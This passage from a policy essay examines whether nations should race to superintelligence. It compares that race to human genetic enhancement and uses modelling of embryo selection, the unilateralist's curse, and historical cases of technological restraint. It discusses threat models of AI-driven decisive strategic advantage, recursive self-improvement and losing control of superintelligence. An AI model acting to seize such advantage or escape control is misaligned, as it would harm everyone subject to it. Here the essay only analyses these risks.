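Nucleus's 19% is above the sceptical limit partly because the company adjusted it upward. The company tested its score on siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study whose 13-question reasoning test measures intelligence imprecisely. Adjusting for this is reasonable, since parents care about ability and not about one short test. But the adjustment is large, because people's results on the test correlate at only about 0.6 from one sitting to the next. Without the adjustment, the 19% would be nearer 12%, and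 the gain from ten embryos would be about 5.5 points. Companies also keep their scoring methods secret, which makes their claims harder to check.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The professional body for American fertility doctors had concluded in December 2025 that nobody should yet use polygenic screening in clinics. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling. This is hard to avoid because the oldest children chosen this way are still in primary school.

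IVF also wastes much of the gain. The best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and then the parents have to use the next one. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016–17, modelled these losses for two groups of real patients. Choosing among ten embryos with the best score available then should have added about 3 points, but the patients could expect only 0.4 to 0.7. If losses today were proportionally as large, a gain of 7 points would shrink to between 1 and 2.

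### Larger changes

Using more embryos is a poor way to get a large gain. As the table shows, going from 10 embryos to 100 adds less than going from 1 to 10, and no woman can safely supply 100 eggs in one cycle. Scientists might overcome this limit by turning ordinary cells into eggs. Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, is trying to do this with blood cells, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*.

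Lab-made eggs and sperm would also allow iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Each round might take six months instead of a human generation. Carl Shulman first described the method in its current form in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of picking the best of ten might add up to 65 points. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, they expected ordinary selection to have significant "but likely not drastic" effects over 50 years. They expected very large changes only if lab-made eggs and sperm worked in humans.

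*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated in 2016–17 that iterated selection was more than ten years away and would cost $1 million to $100 million to do once. The final embryos would also mix the genes of many donors, which would weaken the genetic tie between parents and child. Nobody knows whether a polygenic score still works on people far outside the range of those it was built from. A score that predicts differences between ordinary people might predict very little, or something harmful, at 65 IQ points above the average.

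Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting person's descendants inherit the change too. Selection can only choose among variants the parents already have, whereas editing can introduce others. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. Early human embryos are bad at this repair, and up to half of their cells can end up with missing or extra pieces of chromosome. Base editing cuts only one strand and swaps a single DNA letter.

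In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (2026), Jerabek, Kim and colleagues compared CRISPR-Cas9 with base editing at Columbia University. They targeted a gene that affects cholesterol and two genes for a form of haemoglobin that the body normally makes before birth. After CRISPR-Cas9, more than a third of their attempts to read the targeted stretch of DNA failed, a likely sign of serious damage. After base editing, the stretch was a normal length in every sample they checked, and the targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 samples they examined.

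Base editing still left two problems. When the team injected the editor as RNA, none of 19 embryos developed beyond the first few cell divisions, though about a third did when the team injected it as a protein. Seven of the nine embryos the team could check were also mosaic, meaning that only some of their cells had the edit. Jerabek and colleagues think that editing earlier, soon after fertilisation, might prevent this.

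These results matter most for diseases that depend on one gene. Raising intelligence is much harder, because each edit would add very little. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, 10 points would require 100 edits. If each edit worked in 99% of cells, only about 37% of cells would have all 100. Scientists would also have to know which variants to edit. Polygenic scores use variants that predict intelligence, but editing many of them would do nothing, because they don't affect intelligence and are only close on the chromosome to variants that do.

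### A national programme in numbers

Imagine that a government persuades 10% of parents to use embryo selection and that their children gain 10 points each, more than any current score could deliver. In an ordinary generation, about 0.135% of people have an IQ above 145. Among the selected children the share would be about 0.98%, roughly seven times as high. For everyone born that year it would be

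0.9 × 0.135% + 0.1 × 0.98% ≈ 0.22%.

The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so about 7,900 people born there each year would have IQs above 145, instead of 4,900. China has more than twice as many births, so if IQ has the same distribution there, it would still have more people above 145 without a programme of its own.

At $50,000 for each family, the bottom of the range that City News Service gives for a full cycle, the American programme would cost $18 billion a year. That is about $6 million for each additional person above 145, though the other selected children would gain too. Each year, 360,000 couples would also have to go through IVF, with its hormone injections and frequent failures, mostly without medical need. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that use could ever exceed 10% of the American population because of these burdens. A country that wants 3,000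 more brilliant people could instead give visas to adults, without waiting for children to grow up.

Children conceived by IVF make up only about 2.6% of American births. If all of them gained 5 IQ points, the share of each year's births with an IQ above 145 would rise from 0.135% to about 0.141%, or about 230 more people a year. The first children from a programme that started in 2027 would turn twenty in about 2048, and the first experienced scientists and officers among them would follow perhaps ten years later.

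### What governments have shown

People feared a Chinese lead in human enhancement before the technology existed. In 2013 the American psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that China might soon use embryo selection to raise the intelligence of each generation, and that after a couple of generations it would be "game over" for Western competitiveness. His main evidence was a project at BGI, a Chinese sequencing company, to study the DNA of about 2,000 very intelligent people. Researchers have since learned that finding the relevant genetic variants takes samples of hundreds of thousands of people, and no national selection programme has come to light in China.

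The clearest official version of the race argument is in *Human Augmentation*, a 2021 joint study by the British Ministry of Defence's think tank and the German armed forces' planning office on technologies for improving human performance. The study says that national interest, rather than any explicit ethical argument, may ultimately dictate whether countries use augmentation. It adds that countries might have to develop it or risk surrendering influence, prosperity and security to those that do. But the study mostly considers technologies such as exoskeletons, wearable sensors, drugs and brain implants, and treats genetic modification as one of the less mature options.

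France's military ethics committee had reached a more restrictive conclusion in 2020. It accepted research on enhancing soldiers, including with drugs and implants, so that French forces would not fall behind. But it rejected enhancements that would weaken a soldier's free will or make it hard to return to civilian life, as well as genetic or eugenic practices that would endanger the soldier's place in society. Florence Parly, the defence minister, summed this up as yes to Iron Man's armour but no to Spider-Man's mutation. She also warned that other countries did not have the same scruples and that France had to be ready for that.

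In the same week John Ratcliffe, then the American director of national intelligence, made the strongest public accusation. He wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that China had tested members of its armed forces in the hope of developing soldiers with "biologically enhanced capabilities". He cited American intelligence but did not describe the tests, date them or say what they had achieved, and the phrase could cover anything from stimulants to genetic changes. China's foreign ministry dismissed the article as lies. The best open research was a 2019 paper for the Jamestown Foundation, in which the analysts Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick found that Chinese military researchers were interested in gene editing but called its use to improve soldiers hypothetical. Ratcliffe may have seen better evidence, but nobody has published any, so the public case for a Chinese programme is very weak.

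The people buying enhancement are rich parents. City News Service, a Chinese outlet, says the customers are mainly Silicon Valley executives and investors, and cites an estimate that the number of children involved reached the hundreds worldwide in 2025. Prices have since come down for some services. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, one woman said she paid Nucleus about $10,000, and her doctor said most patients who hear about the test want it.

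Demand could grow well beyond the rich. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The Center for Genetics and Society (2025), an American group that campaigns against human genetic engineering, complains that companies present embryo selection as a good investment for the nation as well as for families. So far this is only marketing, and no government is a customer.

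### He Jiankui and the law

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9, and a third child followed. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. He was trying to give healthy embryos a resistance that most people lack, which is close to enhancement. Scientists around the world condemned him because nobody could know whether the method was safe. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

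His case supports Hawking's prediction that someone would ignore the rules, but gives little support to fears of a Chinese state programme. The Chinese authorities prosecuted him even though his work was a world first for China. In 2021 China made implanting an edited human embryo a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

Most other countries also forbid it. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found 75 that prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. None explicitly permitted it. The US Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application to try. For three decades, it has also barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but scientists with private money can still edit embryos in the laboratory, as the Columbia team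 did.

Embryo selection already works, and it faces much lighter rules than other methods, at least in the United States. American clinics can legally rank embryos by predicted IQ, whereas British clinics can test only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved.

Several American companies want to go further. Cathy Tie, who founded Origin Genomics in New York, hopes to produce enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift its ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). She wants to prevent inherited diseases such as Huntington's and says her only interest is helping people have healthy children. Origin Genomics says it focuses solely on research. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company working on the same problem, had looked for countries that might allow embryo editing, including the United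 Arab Emirates.

Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doesn't believe the companies, and told NPR that they are "really in the business of embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement". He has some reason for suspicion. About 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss the future of reproduction, and Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* found an unmistakable interest in engineering smarter and stronger humans as well as in preventing disease. But a company with ambitious investors may still be years from enhancing anybody. The more immediate worry is probably what the legal scholar R. Alta Charo calls "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics set up wherever the rules are loosest.

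### Advantage for some or benefit for all

The case for a nation being first depends partly on whether the benefits of enhancement come from being ahead of other people or would remain if everyone were enhanced, a distinction Bostrom draws in *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003). Tall men earn more on average, but if every man grew three inches, none would gain an advantage and there would be the added expense of things like bigger beds. A stronger immune system would be just as useful if everyone had one, and it would also protect other people by reducing the spread of infections.

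Intelligence brings some benefits that depend on others not having them and some that others share. A place at a famous university is valuable mainly because others don't get it, but a new vaccine helps people who had nothing to do with its invention. The same is true between countries. If China raised a generation of exceptional scientists, the United States would have reason to fear those who designed weapons and to welcome those who cured cancer. The race argument counts only the weapons designers. Some of the scientists' knowledge would spread through journals and trade, so a rival's success with enhancement could even leave another country better off. That is hard to imagine if the rival had a decisive strategic advantage.

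Within a country, the relative benefits are harder to dismiss. A cycle costing $50,000 or more would help rich families get their children into the best schools and jobs, and those children could then afford better selection for their own. A government could reduce this unfairness by paying for everyone, but that would enlarge the programme and put more pressure on parents who did not want to take part.

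The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the enhanced children would be victims too. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), he argues that if genetic enhancement keeps improving, each year's children will be less capable than those born a few years later. Parents would give a child the best genes available, but those genes would go out of date, as phones do. Because enhancements have to be made at conception, the child could not get the later ones and might be obsolete as a worker before 30. Competition would push the next parents to buy the newest enhancements anyway.

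Bostrom's distinction limits this objection. A woman with a healthy heart does not lose it when younger people have healthier ones, and a mathematician can still enjoy mathematics. Progress might also be slow, as it has been for embryo selection, or adults might upgrade themselves with drugs or implants. But Sparrow's argument is strongest when people want enhancement in order to win, and winning is the only reason for enhancement in the race argument. An army that bred officers to be superior would need each new group to be better than the last.

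### A treaty against enhancement

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty that would require every country to outlaw cloning people and altering genes that children will inherit. They worried that enhanced humans might come to see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary people might kill the enhanced first out of fear. Because of this potential for genocide, they compared species-altering experiments to weapons of mass destruction.

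People have committed genocide against groups that hardly differed from them, so the danger is real, but it comes more from hatred and power than from differences in IQ. The comparison also assumes very powerful technology, while today's methods would produce people well within the normal human range. The fear becomes more reasonable with iterated selection or extensive editing, which might create a group whose abilities barely overlap with everyone else's.

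Their treaty would also leave out ordinary embryo selection, since choosing an embryo does not alter its genes. A stricter treaty could include it, but inspectors would have to look inside fertility clinics and ask why a couple had picked one embryo over another. Large-scale editing would probably be easier to notice, because it would involve many doctors, parents and eventually children. But journalists exposed He Jiankui's work only after the twins had been born.

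Scientists have preferred temporary limits. An international commission concluded in 2020 that nobody should try to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until the methods were reliable, and that the first uses should be for serious single-gene diseases. In 2025, several professional bodies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Neither position would rule out enhancement permanently, and both would give governments time to see what the technology can do.

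### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

A few people who fear superintelligence want enhanced humans to come first, and it doesn't matter to them which country enhances its people. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for stopping AI development and making people intelligent enough to solve alignment before anyone resumes it. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which organised the 2025 meeting, has ties to the same circle.

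Smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom considered this in *Superintelligence* and still thought enhancement would probably help. He argued that people can make AI more capable by trial and error, but may have only one chance to control a superintelligence. Succeeding the first time requires foresight, and he expected intelligence to help more with foresight than with trial and error. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how hard the two problems are, and he made it before AI systems could do research themselves.

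Julian Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson raised a different objection in 2008. They argued that greater intelligence would give more people the means of mass killing, and that it takes far fewer people to destroy a society than to protect it. They wanted moral enhancement to come before cognitive enhancement or alongside it. But nobody knows how to select embryos for wisdom, and a government could easily mistake obedience for wisdom.

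The plan's biggest weakness is how long it would take. An embryo selected in 2027 would become a 25-year-old researcher in about 2053, so the plan needs a moratorium on superintelligence that lasts at least a generation. Arranging that moratorium would already solve much of the problem. The extra years would be useful even without enhanced researchers, since AI agents can already do some alignment research. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but no drug, implant or gene therapy makes healthy adults much more intelligent.

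### The five premises

The race argument's first premise, that someone will build the technology anyway, is already partly true of enhancement. Parents are buying embryo selection now, and somebody will probably create more edited babies, because the equipment is cheap and the rules differ from country to country. Enhancement fits Hawking's "someone" better than superintelligence does, since it needs only a clinic rather than many data centres. But a few hundred children in Silicon Valley don't affect the balance of power. For the race argument to work, a government would have to enhance a large part of its population, which is much less certain.

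The second premise, that whoever is first gains lasting dominance, fails for any currently foreseeable method. Suppose that embryo selection adds 5 points to children born in 2030, and that the gain grows by half a point a year. A country that waits until 2036 will get 8 points. Its enhanced children will start work six years after its rival's, but they will be more capable, and the country will have learned from its rival's mistakes. It can also copy the method, because much of the underlying research is public and companies want to sell their services abroad. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* notes that the scores work less well for people without European ancestry, so China would need data from its own population, which is more than large enough to provide it.

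Enhanced people also can't copy themselves or design their successors in a week. They can emigrate, refuse orders or vote against the government that paid for them, so a state that treated them as its property would depend on its most intelligent citizens accepting that treatment.

The third premise is that a rival is trying to win and that its victory would be much worse than one's own. The public evidence that a rival is trying to win is weak, but the claim that its victory would be much worse is more plausible. A dictatorship could force women to undergo IVF, decide which embryos they may use and punish families who refused, which would be terrible for its own citizens even if it gained no power abroad. But another country would not prevent this by enhancing its own children first. It would do more good by accepting refugees or refusing to sell the dictatorship the technology.

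Contrary to the fourth premise, racing would add to the danger, and the people most at risk would be children who could not consent. A government that raced would have to use edited embryos before anyone had followed edited children into adulthood, and the mosaic embryos at Columbia show how much could go wrong. If a mistake became apparent only when the first children were 15, the programme would already have produced 15 years of children with it, and some might pass it on. This danger is far smaller than that of losing control of superintelligence, but the benefit of racing is smaller still, because a rival could not win a sudden victory.

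The fifth premise, that no agreement or threat would do better, is also weaker here than for AI. Most countries with rules on edited pregnancies already prohibit them, and China has jailed someone for creating them. A country could tolerate some cheating by others, since it would have about twenty years between the first secret births and the first enhanced adults to find out and respond. While it waits, it could keep studying genetics and use editing to prevent disease if that becomes safe.

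Only iterated selection could change this judgment. A country that could raise its children's IQ by 50 or 60 points would give its rivals reason to fear it, and they might be unwilling to start twenty years late. Even then, a rival could begin its own programme as soon as it saw that the first children were healthy and unusually clever, perhaps when they were five, and it would be about five years behind.

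## Whether someone will build it in any case

A country that is late to enhance its people can probably catch up, but it might not be able to if it is late to superintelligence. So it matters a lot whether someone will build superintelligence even if one nation holds back, which is the first premise of the race argument. People who say this may mean that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody else would build it soon if a leading country stopped, or that a country's choice to stop would make no difference.

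The race argument depends on superintelligence coming soon. If nobody else would build it before 2150, a nation that holds back has generations to work on safety, negotiate treaties and watch its rivals. Even if somebody else would build it within ten years, holding back would make a difference, because people could do a lot in that time.

The claim that someone will build it eventually is the easiest to defend. If superintelligence is possible, and the chance that someone builds it in a given year never drops below some fixed level, the total chance approaches 100% over time. But at 1% a year, it takes 69 years to reach 50%. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

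### The least cautious builder

Hawking compared self-improving AI to computer viruses, which only one person has to write. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations like this, where several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. All of them make some error, and the one who most overestimates the benefit goes ahead. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who in 1859 brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, where they became the country's most hated pest. Many other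 people could have done the same and had not.

If each of N independent actors has a probability p of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and his co-authors model actors who all want what is best for everyone. Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Governments and companies also want to win, which gives them another reason to go ahead, but the formula for the chance that at least one will is the same whatever their motives.

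Suppose ten actors can build superintelligence, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The table gives the chance for smaller groups, with the same 5% for each actor.

| Independent actors | Chance that someone builds it within a year | Chance within ten years | Average wait | Average wait if one actor drops out |
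|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 64% | 10.3 years | 20.0 years |
| 3 | 14% | 79% | 7.0 years | 10.3 years |
| 5 | 23% | 92% | 4.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 2.5 years | 2.7 years |

If one actor drops out, superintelligence is delayed by only about 11 weeks on average when there are ten actors, but the wait roughly doubles, from ten years to twenty, when there are two. A government may also be able to stop several actors at once. If seven of the ten were American companies, the United States could stop them all and cut the yearly chance that someone builds superintelligence from 40% to 14%.

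These figures assume that each actor decides independently, but real developers read the same research and watch one another. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence of danger turns out to be convincing. Each actor has a 1% chance of going ahead if it does and a 21% chance if it doesn't. On average each actor is still 5% likely to go ahead, but the chance that at least one does falls from 40% to about 26%, because the actors tend to go ahead in the same circumstances.

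Actors may also respond to one another. If one of the ten stops, and this makes the other nine half as likely to go ahead, the yearly chance falls to about 20%. If fear of losing instead makes all ten twice as likely to go ahead, it rises to 65%. So believing that someone will build superintelligence anyway can make it more likely that someone does.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their reasoning, take a vote, or demand stronger evidence when others are in the same position. In one version of their model, each of four actors should go ahead only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse affects every kind of actor, however rational. This offers some comfort if the actors are a few companies whose leaders know one another, but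 less if they are rival governments, since a national law against going ahead binds only one of them.

### How many could build it

Rendall and colleagues cite a study that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries in 2020, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. One country's restraint would hardly matter if all 72 could build superintelligence, but while anyone can start an AGI project, very few people can afford to compete with the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

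A would-be builder also needs chips. Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for the machines that print their finest circuits. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, since any one participant can block a project that needs everyone's cooperation. Building superintelligence currently requires several suppliers to cooperate, so a handful of governments could stop most of the 72 projects from getting far.

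China is the country most likely to manage without those suppliers, but it would start with much less compute. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The number of serious builders is therefore probably closer to ten than to 72, and nearly all of them are in two countries.

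The number is likely to grow as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026), Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year.

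But these are the costs of using a model. Building the first superintelligence will require training a system better than any that exists, and companies are spending more on training each year. The fall in prices also slows. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

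The cost of building a given model probably also falls, though nobody knows how fast it would fall if the leading companies stopped. Suppose that building superintelligence would cost $100 billion today, and that many more companies and governments could afford it at $100 million. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, it would reach $100 million in less than three years. If it fell threefold a year, that would take a little over six years. If a moratorium slowed research and chipmaking so much that the cost fell only 1.5-fold a year, it would take 17 years.

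Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. That lag might grow if the leading developers stopped advancing, since others learn from them. But Rendall and his co-authors expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which is a strong reason to think someone will build it eventually. In the next few years, though, if the United States and China both stopped, the shortage of chips and money would make it hard for anyone else to build it. If only the United States stopped, whether someone else built it would depend mainly on what China did.

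### Technologies that people have held back

Grace argues that people often hold back valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. She thinks they make real choices "in the face of economic forces that are feebler than commonly thought". Her examples support her argument only if somebody stood to gain a lot by going ahead.

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Nearly 30 years later, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human baby exists, although scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem-cell research in 2013 and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. Many countries forbid reproductive cloning, though no worldwide treaty does and the United States has no federal ban. So the least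 cautious person in the world does not always go ahead, or at least does not always succeed. But the incentive to clone a person was weak, because a clone starts life as an ordinary baby, cloned animals often die young, and infertile couples have better options. Grace thinks that genetically altering humans would make a country more competitive, but any gain would be small and slow compared with what governments expect from AI.

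Governments had more reason to want biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons and came into force in 1975. The Soviet government had helped write the treaty but broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted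 to the programme in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons program, which continued after Nixon renounced such weapons, is a strong precedent for the view that a rival will go ahead whatever one's own country does. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were carrying on in secret. But American restraint did the United States little harm. It could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to aim and may infect the army that uses them. The Soviet Union was almost alone in the field for years and gained no dominance from it. A country that held back from superintelligence while a rival went ahead might fare worse.

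The incentive to build nuclear weapons was much stronger. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although Japan, Germany and several others could surely build them. Grace rightly counts this as impressive coordination, but it limited how many countries built the bomb and did not prevent the first from doing so. Many of the countries that hold back also have a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

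Some of Grace's other cases mainly involve caution by a regulator or general neglect. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Patients would have gained enormously in both cases, so a large public benefit is not enough to make somebody act, although AI is not a neglected field.

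Scientists have also delayed work that they badly wanted to do. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues write that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines. The scientists waited even though they had careers and discoveries at stake, but they waited less than a year, and most of them belonged to one small profession. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for pacing research than for banning it permanently.

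Grace also argues that an agreement may not be necessary. People everywhere avoid eating sand without an agreement, because almost nobody would benefit from eating it. Similarly, if governments and companies came to believe that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, they would lose their reason to build it. But even the most optimistic of them would have to believe this.

Past cases of restraint show that people don't build everything they can, but are only weak evidence that people would hold back from superintelligence. None of the technologies that people have held back offered its first builder both vast profits and power over rivals, and AI companies can also make money long before they reach superintelligence.

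### "If I don't, someone else will"

Building superintelligence might be wrong even if someone else would certainly build it. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do the same thing anyway. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. A hired killer could make the same excuse, yet people who judge actions by their consequences, as Glover does, find it hard to answer.

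Glover separates making no difference from making a very small one. In his example, 100 armed bandits rob 100 villagers of their lunch, each bandit taking one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, explains that this share is one whole lunch. A country that adds slightly to a shared danger is in much the same position as a bandit. In the example of ten independent builders, each adds about three percentage points to the yearly chance that somebody builds superintelligence.

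The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits, because his replacement would do all the harm he would have done. People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone took such jobs. Glover doesn't accept this reply, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must include the relevant circumstances, such as the replacement waiting for the job. The answer is then the same as before. Ignoring the circumstances can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and be destroyed because it was the only one that disarmed.

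Glover thinks the side effects of refusing are a better reason to refuse. The scientist could do something useful instead, influence his colleagues, and criticise weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal might also contribute to a spiral in which each person who drops out makes others more likely to drop out. If he is unknown, these effects may be tiny, and Glover accepts that he might be right to take the job if he also has a family to support. But a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a huge effect. The United States is more like Russell than like the unknown scientist, because other governments watch what it does and no country with as much compute is waiting to take its place.

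The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on both sides of this argument. According to Bostrom and his co-authors, he realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which led to Britain's project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. The others finished the bomb without him, but he spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work. He could hardly have had the same authority as a campaigner if he had stayed on the project.

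Some people would refuse the job whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended a similar idea with a story about a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot 20 prisoners. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams said only that it isn't obvious the traveller should accept. Glover admires people who could not bring themselves to shoot, but he thinks that someone who refuses on principle keeps their own hands clean while other people suffer for it. The same criticism would apply to a government that refused to build superintelligence while fully expecting a cruel dictatorship to build it instead.

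Even when the excuse is good, it only removes an objection to taking the job. The scientist still needs a reason to want the job, such as the salary, and a nation still needs the other four premises to justify being the one to build superintelligence.

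## Whether being first brings lasting dominance

Being first to superintelligence matters most if nobody can catch up afterwards. The race argument's second premise is that whoever is first gains lasting dominance. In the strongest version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Bostrom's definition of this term as a level of advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". The United States fell far short of this very high standard in the 1990s, even though it was much richer and better armed than any rival.

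Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of a country's lead in AI may matter more than reaching a particular level, which people often imagine would be enough to defeat anyone with weaker AI. If we number the levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the leader would have to get far ahead and stay there long enough to use its advantage.

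### How a small lead could grow

The usual argument is that the leader can use its AI to speed up AI research. Its systems write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so its next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. The leader pulls away from rivals whose AI was only slightly worse, then uses its much better AI to design weapons, break into the rivals' computers or outproduce their economies before they can catch up.

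Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B. If both advance at the same steady pace, B stays three months behind and A's models remain only slightly better. Now suppose AI speeds up the research, so each year's worth of progress, measured at the original pace, takes half as long as the one before. A's first year's worth takes 12 months, its second takes 6, its third takes 3, and so on. B follows the same path three months later.

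| Months since the start | A's progress, in years at the original pace | B's progress | How much progress B is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 months' worth |
| 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 months' worth |
| 21 | 3 | 2 | 12 months' worth |
| 22.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 18 months' worth |
| 23.25 | 5 | 2.75 | 27 months' worth |

B still reaches every level exactly three months after A, but far more progress now happens in those three months. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez illustrates what two years of progress used to mean. In late 2023, Anthropic's model Claude could not process a photo. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app.

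The example cannot continue past month 24, because by its arithmetic A's progress would then be infinite. In practice, a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take would slow A down. If A got stuck after five years' worth of progress, B would catch up three months later. The feedback loop gives A a brief period of great superiority, which A would have to use to stop B from ever catching up. The three-month lead could also lengthen if A had more chips than B and could run more AI researchers on them, or shorten if B copied A's work.

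### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

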